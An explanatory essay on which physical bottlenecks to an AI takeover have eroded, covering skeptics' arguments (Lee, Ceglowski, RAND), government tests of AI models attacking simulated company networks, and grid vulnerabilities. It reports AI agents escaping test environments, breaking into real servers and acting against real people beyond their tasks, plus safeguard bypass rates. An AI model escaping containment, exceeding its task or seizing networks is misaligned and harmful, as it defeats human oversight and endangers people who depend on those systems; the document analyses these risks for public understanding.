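# Which physical bottlenecks to AI takeover have eroded over the past decade

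## What skeptics said an AI would need in order to take over

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. The idea appeared first in fiction, and the word "robot" comes from a 1920 play with roughly that plot. Serious public argument about it began in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about what might follow once machines think far better than people do. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter, and Stephen Hawking told the BBC that year that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

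Skeptics answered quickly. Some denied that machines would ever become so intelligent, while others accepted the possibility for the sake of argument and asked what such a machine could do. It would be a computer program that depended on people to generate its electricity and replace failed parts. Electricity, spare parts, hands and weapons are physical bottlenecks, meaning material things that an AI would need for a takeover and could not get by thinking alone.

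Objections about physical limits can become outdated in a way that claims about the nature of minds do not, because robots, laboratories and power grids change. An objection that was sound in 2015 may be unsound in late 2026.

### Takeover, extinction and self-sufficiency

Writers on both sides tend to shift from discussing takeover to human extinction, and then to a world where machines operate without people, even though these three outcomes have very different physical requirements.

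To take over, an AI would need enough force, or enough control over things people depend on, to make people stop resisting. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 reply to a skeptical study by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed 1,150 people and after which a country of 9 million surrendered. That is about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. The example shows that a country can surrender after relatively few deaths, but the Dutch were facing an air force and an army already inside their borders, so a takeover with few deaths may still require a lot of equipment.

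Causing human extinction would be much harder than taking over. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, calculated in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in May 2025 that a catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

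In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined self-sufficient AI in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots behind them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died. Of the three, this demands the most equipment. The machines would have to repair everything that wears out, and to grow they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build the power stations and buildings the chips need.

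Cotra notes that AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. A takeover could come sooner, because she finds it plausible that AI systems could hold firm control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. The objection that no machine can keep the power stations going is therefore a good argument against early extinction caused by any AI whose goals require it to keep running. It is a much weaker argument against takeover, since people could still operate the stations after losing control of the world.

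### Noticing it and turning it off

Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, responded to Musk and Hawking by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He added that people would then turn the computers off. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, quoted him in a 2017 Scientific American column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Shermer also mentioned that Google's own AI laboratory, DeepMind, had worked out the concept of an off switch and nicknamed it the "big red button".

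Schmidt's reply implies that a rogue AI, meaning one that acts against the wishes of those responsible for it and outside their control, would have to either escape notice or run on computers that people could not or would not shut down. How hard either would be depends on who owns the computers, how many there are, and what else would stop working if they were shut down.

Shermer built a longer argument on the same premise. He wrote that every doomsday scenario depends on a series of conditions, and that if any one of them fails, the scenario won't happen. He took his conditions from Alan Winfield, a professor of electrical engineering in Bristol, who listed five in 2014: people build an AI equal to a human; it comes to understand fully how it works; it improves itself into a superintelligence; it starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice; and people fail to pull the plug.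 Winfield called the risk improbable but not impossible.

The form of this argument is fine, but its conclusion depends on the probability assigned to each step. Five steps at 50 percent each give a combined probability of about 3 percent, while five at 90 percent each give 59 percent. The probability of a later step can also depend heavily on the earlier ones, since an AI that had already made itself superintelligent would presumably be harder to unplug than the computers Schmidt had in mind. Only the last two of Winfield's ifs concern the physical world.

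### Hands, materials and repair

Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer and essayist, argued in an October 2016 talk in Zagreb, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*, that an artificial intelligence would start out "sitting on a server somewhere, lacking agency in the world" and would have to talk people into doing things for it. He said being smarter than them might not help much, since Stephen Hawking could study his cat for a lifetime and still fail to talk it into a carrier. Nor would having a body guarantee success. His example was the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s, which failed despite truck-mounted machine guns because the birds scattered.

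The jokes make a serious point, that being intelligent does not automatically get you your way. But the animals are a slightly unfair test of it, because people, unlike cats and emus, routinely respond to wages and written instructions. In the same talk, Ceglowski complained that the industry cannot even build a secure webcam. He meant this as a reason to doubt that anyone could program a safe superintelligence, but it is an equally good reason to doubt that a hostile one would stay on its server.

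Ceglowski reproduced Bostrom's list of what an AI would have to master to take over: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A person could do nearly all of that work at a keyboard. Skeptics kept adding the physical requirements that the list mostly left out.

An AI that had taken over would still need industry to replace its worn-out hardware. Ceglowski argued that intelligence belongs to a whole civilization more than to single minds, and that Intel's greatest chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries before they could make microchips again. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a related point in January 2015 in *'Rise of the Machines' is Not a Likely Future (Op-Ed)*. Bostrom's story relies on an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design better machines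 at an accelerating rate. Littman wrote that this would take more than ingenuity, because somebody also has to build the computers out of real-world resources, and production costs had been rising exponentially along with computer speeds. He was arguing about how fast AI could improve, which is a narrower question than whether it could take over.

The most developed case comes from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has been making it since 2014. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarized his first version, which appeared at Vox that August. Lee wrote that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair, and probably always would. Robots able to build, fix and supply every machine in the world would themselves be fantastically complex, he argued, and would need still more robots to service them, leading to an infinite regress. Living things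 avoid this problem because their cells copy themselves, but robots had nothing similar. He added that any plausible takeover plan would need the cooperation of thousands of people, and that a computer would be no better than a human scientist at enlisting them in an evil plot.

The regress ends once robots can repair other robots of their kind and make the parts, which is a very hard engineering problem. Lee conceded that this was possible but thought it unlikely any time soon.

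In May 2023 he made a fuller argument in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He wrote that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would begin with none of them. His main example was the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw in 1939 that such a weapon might be possible, but he could not build one himself. That took the Manhattan Project, with tens of thousands of workers and billions of dollars, and President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use the bombs. An AI with an idea for a superweapon would likewise need help to build it, and would then need to keep control of it.

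Lee doubted that an AI could get the human help it would need. A takeover would require co-conspirators who work on a project for months or years and hide it from their families. He found it hard to imagine software inspiring that sort of loyalty, though gullible strangers might send an AI money or give away a secret. He also pointed out that services that look automatic depend on large staffs. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would soon stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it. Robots could not replace these workers. There were far fewer industrial robots than workers, most robots did one job in one factory, and few if any could repair an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failed server.

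Unlike the other skeptics, Lee attached conditions to his view. He wrote that robots might be doing a large share of physical work in a few decades, and that a takeover would then be more plausible, though still gradual, with plenty of time to change course. He therefore proposed a policy he called "physicalism", which would keep people in charge of the physical world. Under this policy, power plants and pipelines would stay off the internet, human operators would keep control of military drones, and governments would be cautious about letting self-driving cars and humanoid robots spread. On this view, the bottlenecks are partly a matter of choice, and a society could choose to remove them.

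Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, made the most recent academic statement of the case in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that December. According to a summary Georgia Tech published in January 2026, he argues that an AI could get beyond human control only if it had robots to do its bidding and the power source and infrastructure to maintain itself, which a data center alone could not manage. This is a brief part of his argument, much of which is that the notion of general intelligence in a machine is flawed and that people read human traits into software. The article's subtitle calls AGI, a machine with human-level or greater intelligence across the board, an illusion. A first version came out in May 2024, and the Internet Governance Project, which Mueller directs, announced it under the title *Did AGI Write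 This Paper?* (2024).

Mueller also says that when a machine does something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. Like Schmidt's off switch, this milder remedy works only if the scientists know that something is wrong and still have access to the machine. Lee listed energy, raw materials and repair as the requirements in 2014, and Mueller listed robots, power and infrastructure eleven years later. The objection has hardly changed, and whether it still holds depends on the state of the equipment.

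### RAND's four conditions

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, reached a similar list by a different method. Vermeer, an engineer and a mathematician began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human being, leaving aside lesser catastrophes and whether an AI would ever try.

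Vermeer and his RAND colleagues examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. They concluded that nuclear war would be cataclysmic but would most likely leave survivors. They judged disease a plausible extinction threat, although communities that isolated themselves would make killing everyone very difficult. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, but a deliberate and hidden effort to heat the planet by other means could be. Two of the three routes therefore remained possible, so the hypothesis that AI could not cause extinction did not fully hold. Vermeer stresses that each route would be immensely hard and that none could happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reported that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do considerable damage if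 somebody programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

For the bottleneck question, the useful part is the list of four things that an AI would need:

1. It would have to acquire the objective of causing human extinction.
2. It would have to gain control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical factories.
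3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide its actions for long enough to succeed.
4. It would have to carry on without people to support it, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI that lacked any of these would fail. Vermeer still thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

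Apart from the first item, which is about goals, the list is close to Lee's earlier one of infrastructure, co-conspirators and a way to do without the repair crews. The team started from the effects of weapons and Lee, a journalist, started from the history of technology, so the fact that they nearly agree is some reason to take the list seriously.

The Existential Risk Observatory objected that RAND had measured the wrong thing. It argued that those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects, and that once an AI was in control, extinction could follow by any means and over any length of time. This seems right about takeover. An AI in control of a living population would not need the fourth item on the list, at least for a while, but it would still need the second and third.

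### The reply: use what people have already built

Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes the blog Cold Takes, had answered the "no body" objection in 2022. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he argued that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if for some reason they all worked toward it. He assumed an AI about as capable as a person working remotely, not a superintelligence. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

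Karnofsky argued that these copies, though they would have no bodies, could recruit human allies, earn money and operate machines remotely. He asked readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled people on another planet, determined to bring down civilization and connected to Earth only by the internet, and he expected most readers would worry. He also expected people to do much of this work for the AIs by using them throughout the economy, possibly in direct control of robots and weapons, because doing so would be profitable.

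The website that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same argument more bluntly. Its page *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization* says that an AI does not need to create its own supply chain from scratch, because it can "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it develops something better. It could use existing computers, robots and laboratories to build the next generation of each until it was self-sufficient. The site gives a smaller head count than Karnofsky does. Its guess is that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025, which it compares to a small nation.

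Lee responded to Karnofsky's post in the comments at Understanding AI. He wrote that an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers still could not simply start building an army. In most rich countries, a large factory needs a permit, and the local authorities will want to meet whoever is in charge. The workers will figure out what they are making, and some of them will report it. Lee conceded that a superintelligence might think of something he could not. But he argued that a first-rate military takes materials, infrastructure and time as well as money and know-how, and he expected any newcomer to get "noticed and stopped" long before it became a global threat.

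Both sides argue from human prehistory. Lee imagines a time machine dropping a modern weapons expert among Neanderthals 100,000 years ago, where he is killed or starves long before he can make a gun. The book's website observes that a handful of humans started out naked on the savannah and ended up with a technological civilization, and that an AI would start with that civilization already in place. Both observations are true, but the humans took a very long time, and nobody with the power to stop them was watching. The disagreement is therefore about which human resources an AI could use, how long it would need them, and whether the people providing them would realize what it was doing.

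If an AI can borrow human factories and labor, its bottlenecks are access to those factories, people willing to do what the machines cannot, and enough time before somebody objects. It does not need a robot factory of its own, and it would need full self-sufficiency only later. In 2026, Cotra and Lee still differed by decades on how much later, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

### Four questions to put to each requirement

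Most bottlenecks have only partly eroded, and four separate questions help establish how far. Driverless taxis are a convenient and benign example.

Statements by Lee, himself a skeptic, show one barrier slowly eroding: whether AI can drive in a test. He recalls that about ten years ago the software at Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99 percent of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long the rest would take. In his 2023 essay, he wrote that people would have a fully self-driving car "at some point". Three years later, in his exchange with Cotra, he said that Waymo basically had working technology.

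Lee is much less impressed by how widely the equipment is used. He expects it will take Waymo years to make most taxis driverless, since someone has to build the factories and win over the regulators. He once visited a university campus where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunch at four miles an hour, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. A successful test shows that a task is within reach of AI, but a rogue AI could use only the machines that exist.

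One test of automated equipment is whether someone can operate it over a network with nobody on site. A driverless taxi needs no one at the wheel during a trip, but between trips it needs a person to clean the seats, change a tire or fetch the car when it breaks down. Much automated equipment is similar, with software doing nearly all of the task and people doing the rest. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot does 99 percent of the work and someone still has to be there for the other 1 percent. That remaining share looks trivial in a test report, but it can keep a whole workforce indispensable.

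Schmidt asks whether people can notice and stop an AI takeover, and the answer depends on the kind of machine the AI uses. People would easily notice a driverless taxi ignoring red lights, and the operating company can order its cars to pull over. But that order travels over a network, so it works only while the company controls the network. To address this weakness, Lee proposed in 2023 making the cars provably secure against hacking if possible, giving passengers a manual override, and, if neither is enough, limiting how many such cars go on the road.

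## Breaking into computer networks

Much of the equipment that an AI would need for a takeover, including driverless taxis, stays under its owners' control only while their networks are secure. DARPA's *CGC*, a page about a hacking contest that the US Defense Department's research agency held in 2016, says everything from household appliances to major military platforms increasingly depends on the internet.

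A rogue AI must get past computer security before it can use robots, laboratories or power stations, however capable they are. If it succeeds, it can use whatever their owners have installed. However, some military equipment is not connected to any network, and taking over a machine's controls does not give the machine new abilities.

This is also the least physical of the bottlenecks. Whoever has a model that passes a hacking test can run as many copies as their computers allow, from anywhere, whereas somebody still has to manufacture thousands of robots after one passes a test. Security was already poor in 2016, as Ceglowski's complaint about webcams shows, but nobody had a machine that could exploit it without a human expert.

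### What hacking machines could do in 2016

DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the first hacking tournament in which every contestant was a machine. DARPA said at the time that finding and fixing software flaws was "still effectively artisanal", with professionals searching millions of lines of code. The agency wanted defenses that worked as fast as attacks.

One hundred teams entered and seven reached the final in Las Vegas that August, according to an essay reposted on group.lt. The finalists' machines had ten hours to find flaws in software that nobody had analyzed before, use those flaws against their rivals and repair their own copies, all without help from their builders. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. DARPA (2016) announced that Mayhem would be the first machine invited to the DEF CON conference's capture-the-flag contest, a hacking competition for human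 teams.

The machines could find flaws in unfamiliar code and write patches for them, Computerworld reported. The organizers also included some famous old flaws to see whether such machines would have caught them at the time. Six of the seven machines patched the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003, according to Dark Reading's *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

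The machines could do little else. They ran on Decree, an operating system made for the purpose, so, as Gizmodo noted, nobody could simply use them on real computers. Mayhem crashed more than halfway through but still won because of its early lead. Computerworld did not expect it to do well against people, who were thought to be better at strategy and intuition. The organizers also gave the machines the programs to examine. The machines did not have to work out how an unfamiliar company's network fitted together, choose a target in it and recover when a plan failed, which is how a human intruder spends most of the time.

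### The Last Ones

The best public measurements of that broader skill come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI wrote in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

Some of AISI's tests are short puzzles that each require one skill. No model could solve any of the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, solved 73 percent of them. But a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defense skills.

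One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from a first look around to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

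Models did better in AISI's next round of tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial controls, which it had failed in April.

AISI acknowledged that The Last Ones was an easy target. Its designers had planted weaknesses for the models to find, and the models started with access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but that its performance against good defenses was uncertain. AISI then began building a better-defended network.

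### Zero Energy

The new range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. This time, AISI did not plant a way in. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and left them to work out how.

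AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
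|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months spent building the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares making a test with passing it, and does not show how long human attackers would have needed.

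AISI was struck by how the models worked as well as how often they succeeded. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in any earlier range. Henry de Zoete, its chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

AISI turned off the models' safeguards, the refusals and filters that a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with the released version. This matters less for the question of AI takeover, because such safeguards mainly restrict what users can get from a model, and the worry about a rogue AI is that its developer's restrictions have already failed. Testing without safeguards is a reasonable way to find out what such a system could do.

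The lack of defenders is a more serious gap. Zero Energy's machines had automated protection, but no security staff watched for intruders and no person or AI responded to them. The test therefore leaves open Schmidt's old question about whether people would notice, and it cannot show whether either model could have kept its access or done damage in a working company. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took longer than 15 hours, which would have given competent defenders a long time to notice it.

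The models also started in a better position than AISI had intended, because a mistake in the network setup let them reach internal systems from the beginning. They still had no login details, but AISI treats the runs as if an attacker already had a foothold inside. On that reading, the result is better evidence about taking over a network from within than about getting into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

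Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several smaller caveats from the institute's technical report. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked the most recent security updates, and the goal was narrow. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old equipment, and AISI says such a network is unusual today. A larger network would give an intruder more ways in, but also more to navigate.

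Other limitations of the test could have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" because better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. It adds that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

The Astra models solved the range in all 23 attempts, while their predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a few months older, never solved it. The setup error and the missing defenders make it hard to say how dangerous the Astra models would be to a real company, but they are a poor explanation for such a large difference between the models.

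### Tests on real products

Cyber ranges are simulations, but the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on current off-the-shelf software and hardware. In Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, testers give a model a security objective they can check, without planting a flaw for it to find.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges labeled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Both models did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's labels, which are predictions, are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any challenge labeled Elite, the highest difficulty.

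Along the way, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days (flaws not yet known to a product's makers) in widely used software and in mobile devices. Irregular is reporting them to those responsible for the affected products and has not published the technical details.

In the same evaluation, the average success rate on simulated operations with many stages rose from 27 to 59 percent, but on a smaller set of tasks about evading defenses it hardly changed, from 51 to 52 percent. This is only one evaluation from one company, but it suggests that models have lately improved much more at getting into systems than at staying hidden.

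Irregular judged overall that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its successes did not extend to "fully hardened targets". AISI, however, reported that the same model had compromised a hardened network every time. The two are probably using "hardened" differently. AISI's network followed many standard good practices, which is more than most companies do but less than the best-protected products offer.

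OpenAI classes a model as "Critical" for hacking if it meets either of two criteria. The first is finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models as Critical, and AISI says its results support that rating for the two Astra models. The Zero Energy runs fit the second criterion. Irregular's results fall some way short of the first, with most medium and hard challenges still unsolved.

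### How fast the models are improving

AISI also tries to measure progress with a single number, the time horizon. It records or estimates how long each of a set of hacking tasks takes a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability, such as 80 percent. A model with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80 percent of hacking tasks that take an expert an hour.

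In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, the length of the tasks grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. METR found a similar doubling time for ordinary software engineering, about 4.2 months.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI said it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend. Its tasks had become too short to settle the question, because both models solved nearly all of the longest ones. AISI had also limited how much text a model could process on each task, and without that limit the success rates would have been too high to calculate a time horizon reliably.

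The estimates are good evidence that progress takes months rather than years, but weak evidence about any particular date. They cover only tasks in which nobody fights back, for example by changing passwords, disconnecting a machine or calling the police. There is no reason to think that the difficulty of beating an active defender halves every few months.

### Whether AI could take over the internet

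Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on September 12, 2026, asking the industry to slow down. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026) reported his warning that, unless companies devoted more time to safeguards, a swarm of AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little or no human help) might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year.

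In July an OpenAI system got out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, in most cases by basic means.

Amodei was thinking of a network of hijacked computers that could do billions of dollars of damage, and more as AI becomes more powerful. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) compares this with the 2024 outage, when a faulty update from one security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. That outage shows how much depends on a few suppliers, but it is also slightly reassuring, because it hit many of the same services at once and people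 repaired it. An AI holding the internet against human resistance would be much harder to deal with, but it would still need the people who, as Lee pointed out, keep the internet running.

Some researchers think the summer's incidents are poor evidence for any of this. Vishal Misra, a professor of computing, told Ortutay that the agents had done exactly what they were trained to do, and that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". On this view, people told AI systems to break into things and the systems broke into more than those people intended, without having developed an agenda of their own.

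Misra's explanation also fits an incident at AISI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a small number of runs in which agents with internet access went beyond their assigned task and took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest tests. It then tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design, and by October 1 it was able to resume most of its work. When it ran Zero Energy in November, the models had no internet access.

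Lax security explains much of what happened over the summer, and testers can fix it, but this is less comforting than Misra's remark makes it sound. Within a few months, several of the richest technology companies and a government institute that specializes in AI security failed to contain their own agents. If these organizations were careless, ordinary companies are unlikely to be more careful. Whether an agent has its own agenda also makes little difference to the owner of a server it has broken into, although it greatly affects whether the agent would go on to seek control of anything else.

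Amodei's forecast covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet. The tests published since he wrote it make the hacking part more believable. They provide almost no evidence on whether a swarm could keep what it had taken once the owners tried to take it back.

### What defenders have done

Owners can use the same skill as attackers to find flaws in their systems and then fix them for good, and this has started to happen on a large scale. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand in its core in one month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Horne as saying that the danger comes from flaws people had "tolerated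 for far too long", not from new attack methods invented by AI.

Developers have also tried to give defenders a head start. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra because of concerns about hacking. In a company test built around 20 serious flaws, the model had found and exploited two more that were previously unknown, which OpenAI said it was reporting to the software's maintainers. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for the public and a less restricted version for a smaller group of approved security users, whose activity the company still monitors.

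Safeguards against misuse have improved but can still be bypassed. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still worked, and a determined user can try many times.

Limited release can only delay wider access to such capabilities, because other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run privately. Their developers cannot monitor or withdraw them, and users can often remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

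If the same gap applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, a freely available equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. It could take longer, because the comparison covered the period before Mythos Preview's jump in April, and AISI says it does not predict whether open models will repeat jumps of that size. Open models were also further behind on The Last Ones, which requires a model to keep working for a long time, than on short tasks.

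Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He cited the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all offensive problems are technical problems". An attacker can run an AI agent on somebody else's network without caring whether it breaks something, but a hospital that runs one on its own network may lose the systems its patients depend on. The hospital therefore needs testing, approval and someone to take responsibility.

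In September, and again in early November, officials had seen a surge in patches but no matching rise in attacks. Then, on November 24, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were people using cheap AI models and widely available tools to do familiar things faster and more often. In its annual review, the NCSC likewise expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing what they want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

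On the day the Zero Energy results came out, the agency responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told organizations to reassess their risks. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarizes the agency's practical advice as exposing less to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

Installing updates that quickly will be hard for any organization that currently takes weeks. Exposing fewer systems to the internet is the older idea, and close to Lee's 2023 proposal to keep power plants and pipelines off it altogether. It works equally well against a criminal, a foreign government or a rogue AI, and it does not depend on knowing how good the next model will be. But companies have spent the past decade doing the opposite, connecting more of their equipment, usually because remote control saved them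 money.

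## Disrupting or controlling electricity grids

Electricity companies have put more of their equipment online over the past decade. A rogue AI could hurt people by cutting off the power, but to take over and keep control, it would need electricity for its own computers and any factories it relied on. Hackers have caused several outages, at least brief ones, but no hacker, human or AI, is known to have run a grid against its operators' wishes.

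### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must always produce almost exactly as much as customers use. Operators track this balance by watching the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles per second in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when customers use more than the stations produce, because the spinning generators slow down slightly, and it rises when customers use less. Automatic controls correct small errors within seconds, and control-room staff handle bigger and slower ones by telling stations to produce more or less.

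Operators also have to keep voltage, roughly the electrical pressure on the lines, within limits in every region. If frequency or voltage strays too far, protective devices automatically disconnect power stations, lines or customers before equipment burns out. But each disconnection upsets the balance for everything still connected, so a local fault can become a national one even when every device works as intended.

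### What has gone online since 2015

Grid operators have controlled large substations, where lines meet and voltages change, remotely for decades. Since 2015, remote control has spread to much smaller equipment. The International Energy Agency reported in 2023 that spending on digital equipment for grids had grown by more than half since 2015 and made up about a fifth of all grid investment. It also estimated that the world had more than a billion smart meters, which send their readings over a network, in 2022, ten times as many as in 2010. According to US government figures, the country had about 65 million smart meters in 2015, or 43 percent of all its electricity meters, and about 119 million in 2022, or 72 percent.

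The bigger change is that more power now comes from distributed energy resources, which are small, scattered power sources and batteries, such as rooftop solar panels. Their owners or manufacturers often manage them over the internet. According to the IEA's solar research program, the world's solar capacity grew from roughly 230 gigawatts at the end of 2015 to more than 2,200 at the end of 2024, a large part of it on roofs. Grid operators who once dealt with a few hundred big stations now depend on millions of small ones, many on networks that the electricity company does not own.

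This gives an intruder more equipment to reach remotely. It also makes the loss of any one site matter less, and sites with equipment from different manufacturers do not all fail in the same way.

### What attackers have achieved so far

The first confirmed blackout caused by hackers came on December 23, 2015, when attackers struck three electricity distribution companies in western Ukraine. Nearly 225,000 customers lost power, according to CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, a case summary from a NATO-affiliated cyber defense center in Estonia. The outages lasted one to six hours, according to teaching notes from LMU, a university in Munich. Workers restored power by hand at the substations, but the control systems took much longer to recover. Two months later, the companies were still operating under constraints, according to a US government alert.

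Ten years later, attackers tried a broader attack in Poland. On December 29, 2025, during frost and snowstorms, they hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large combined heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer security incident response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

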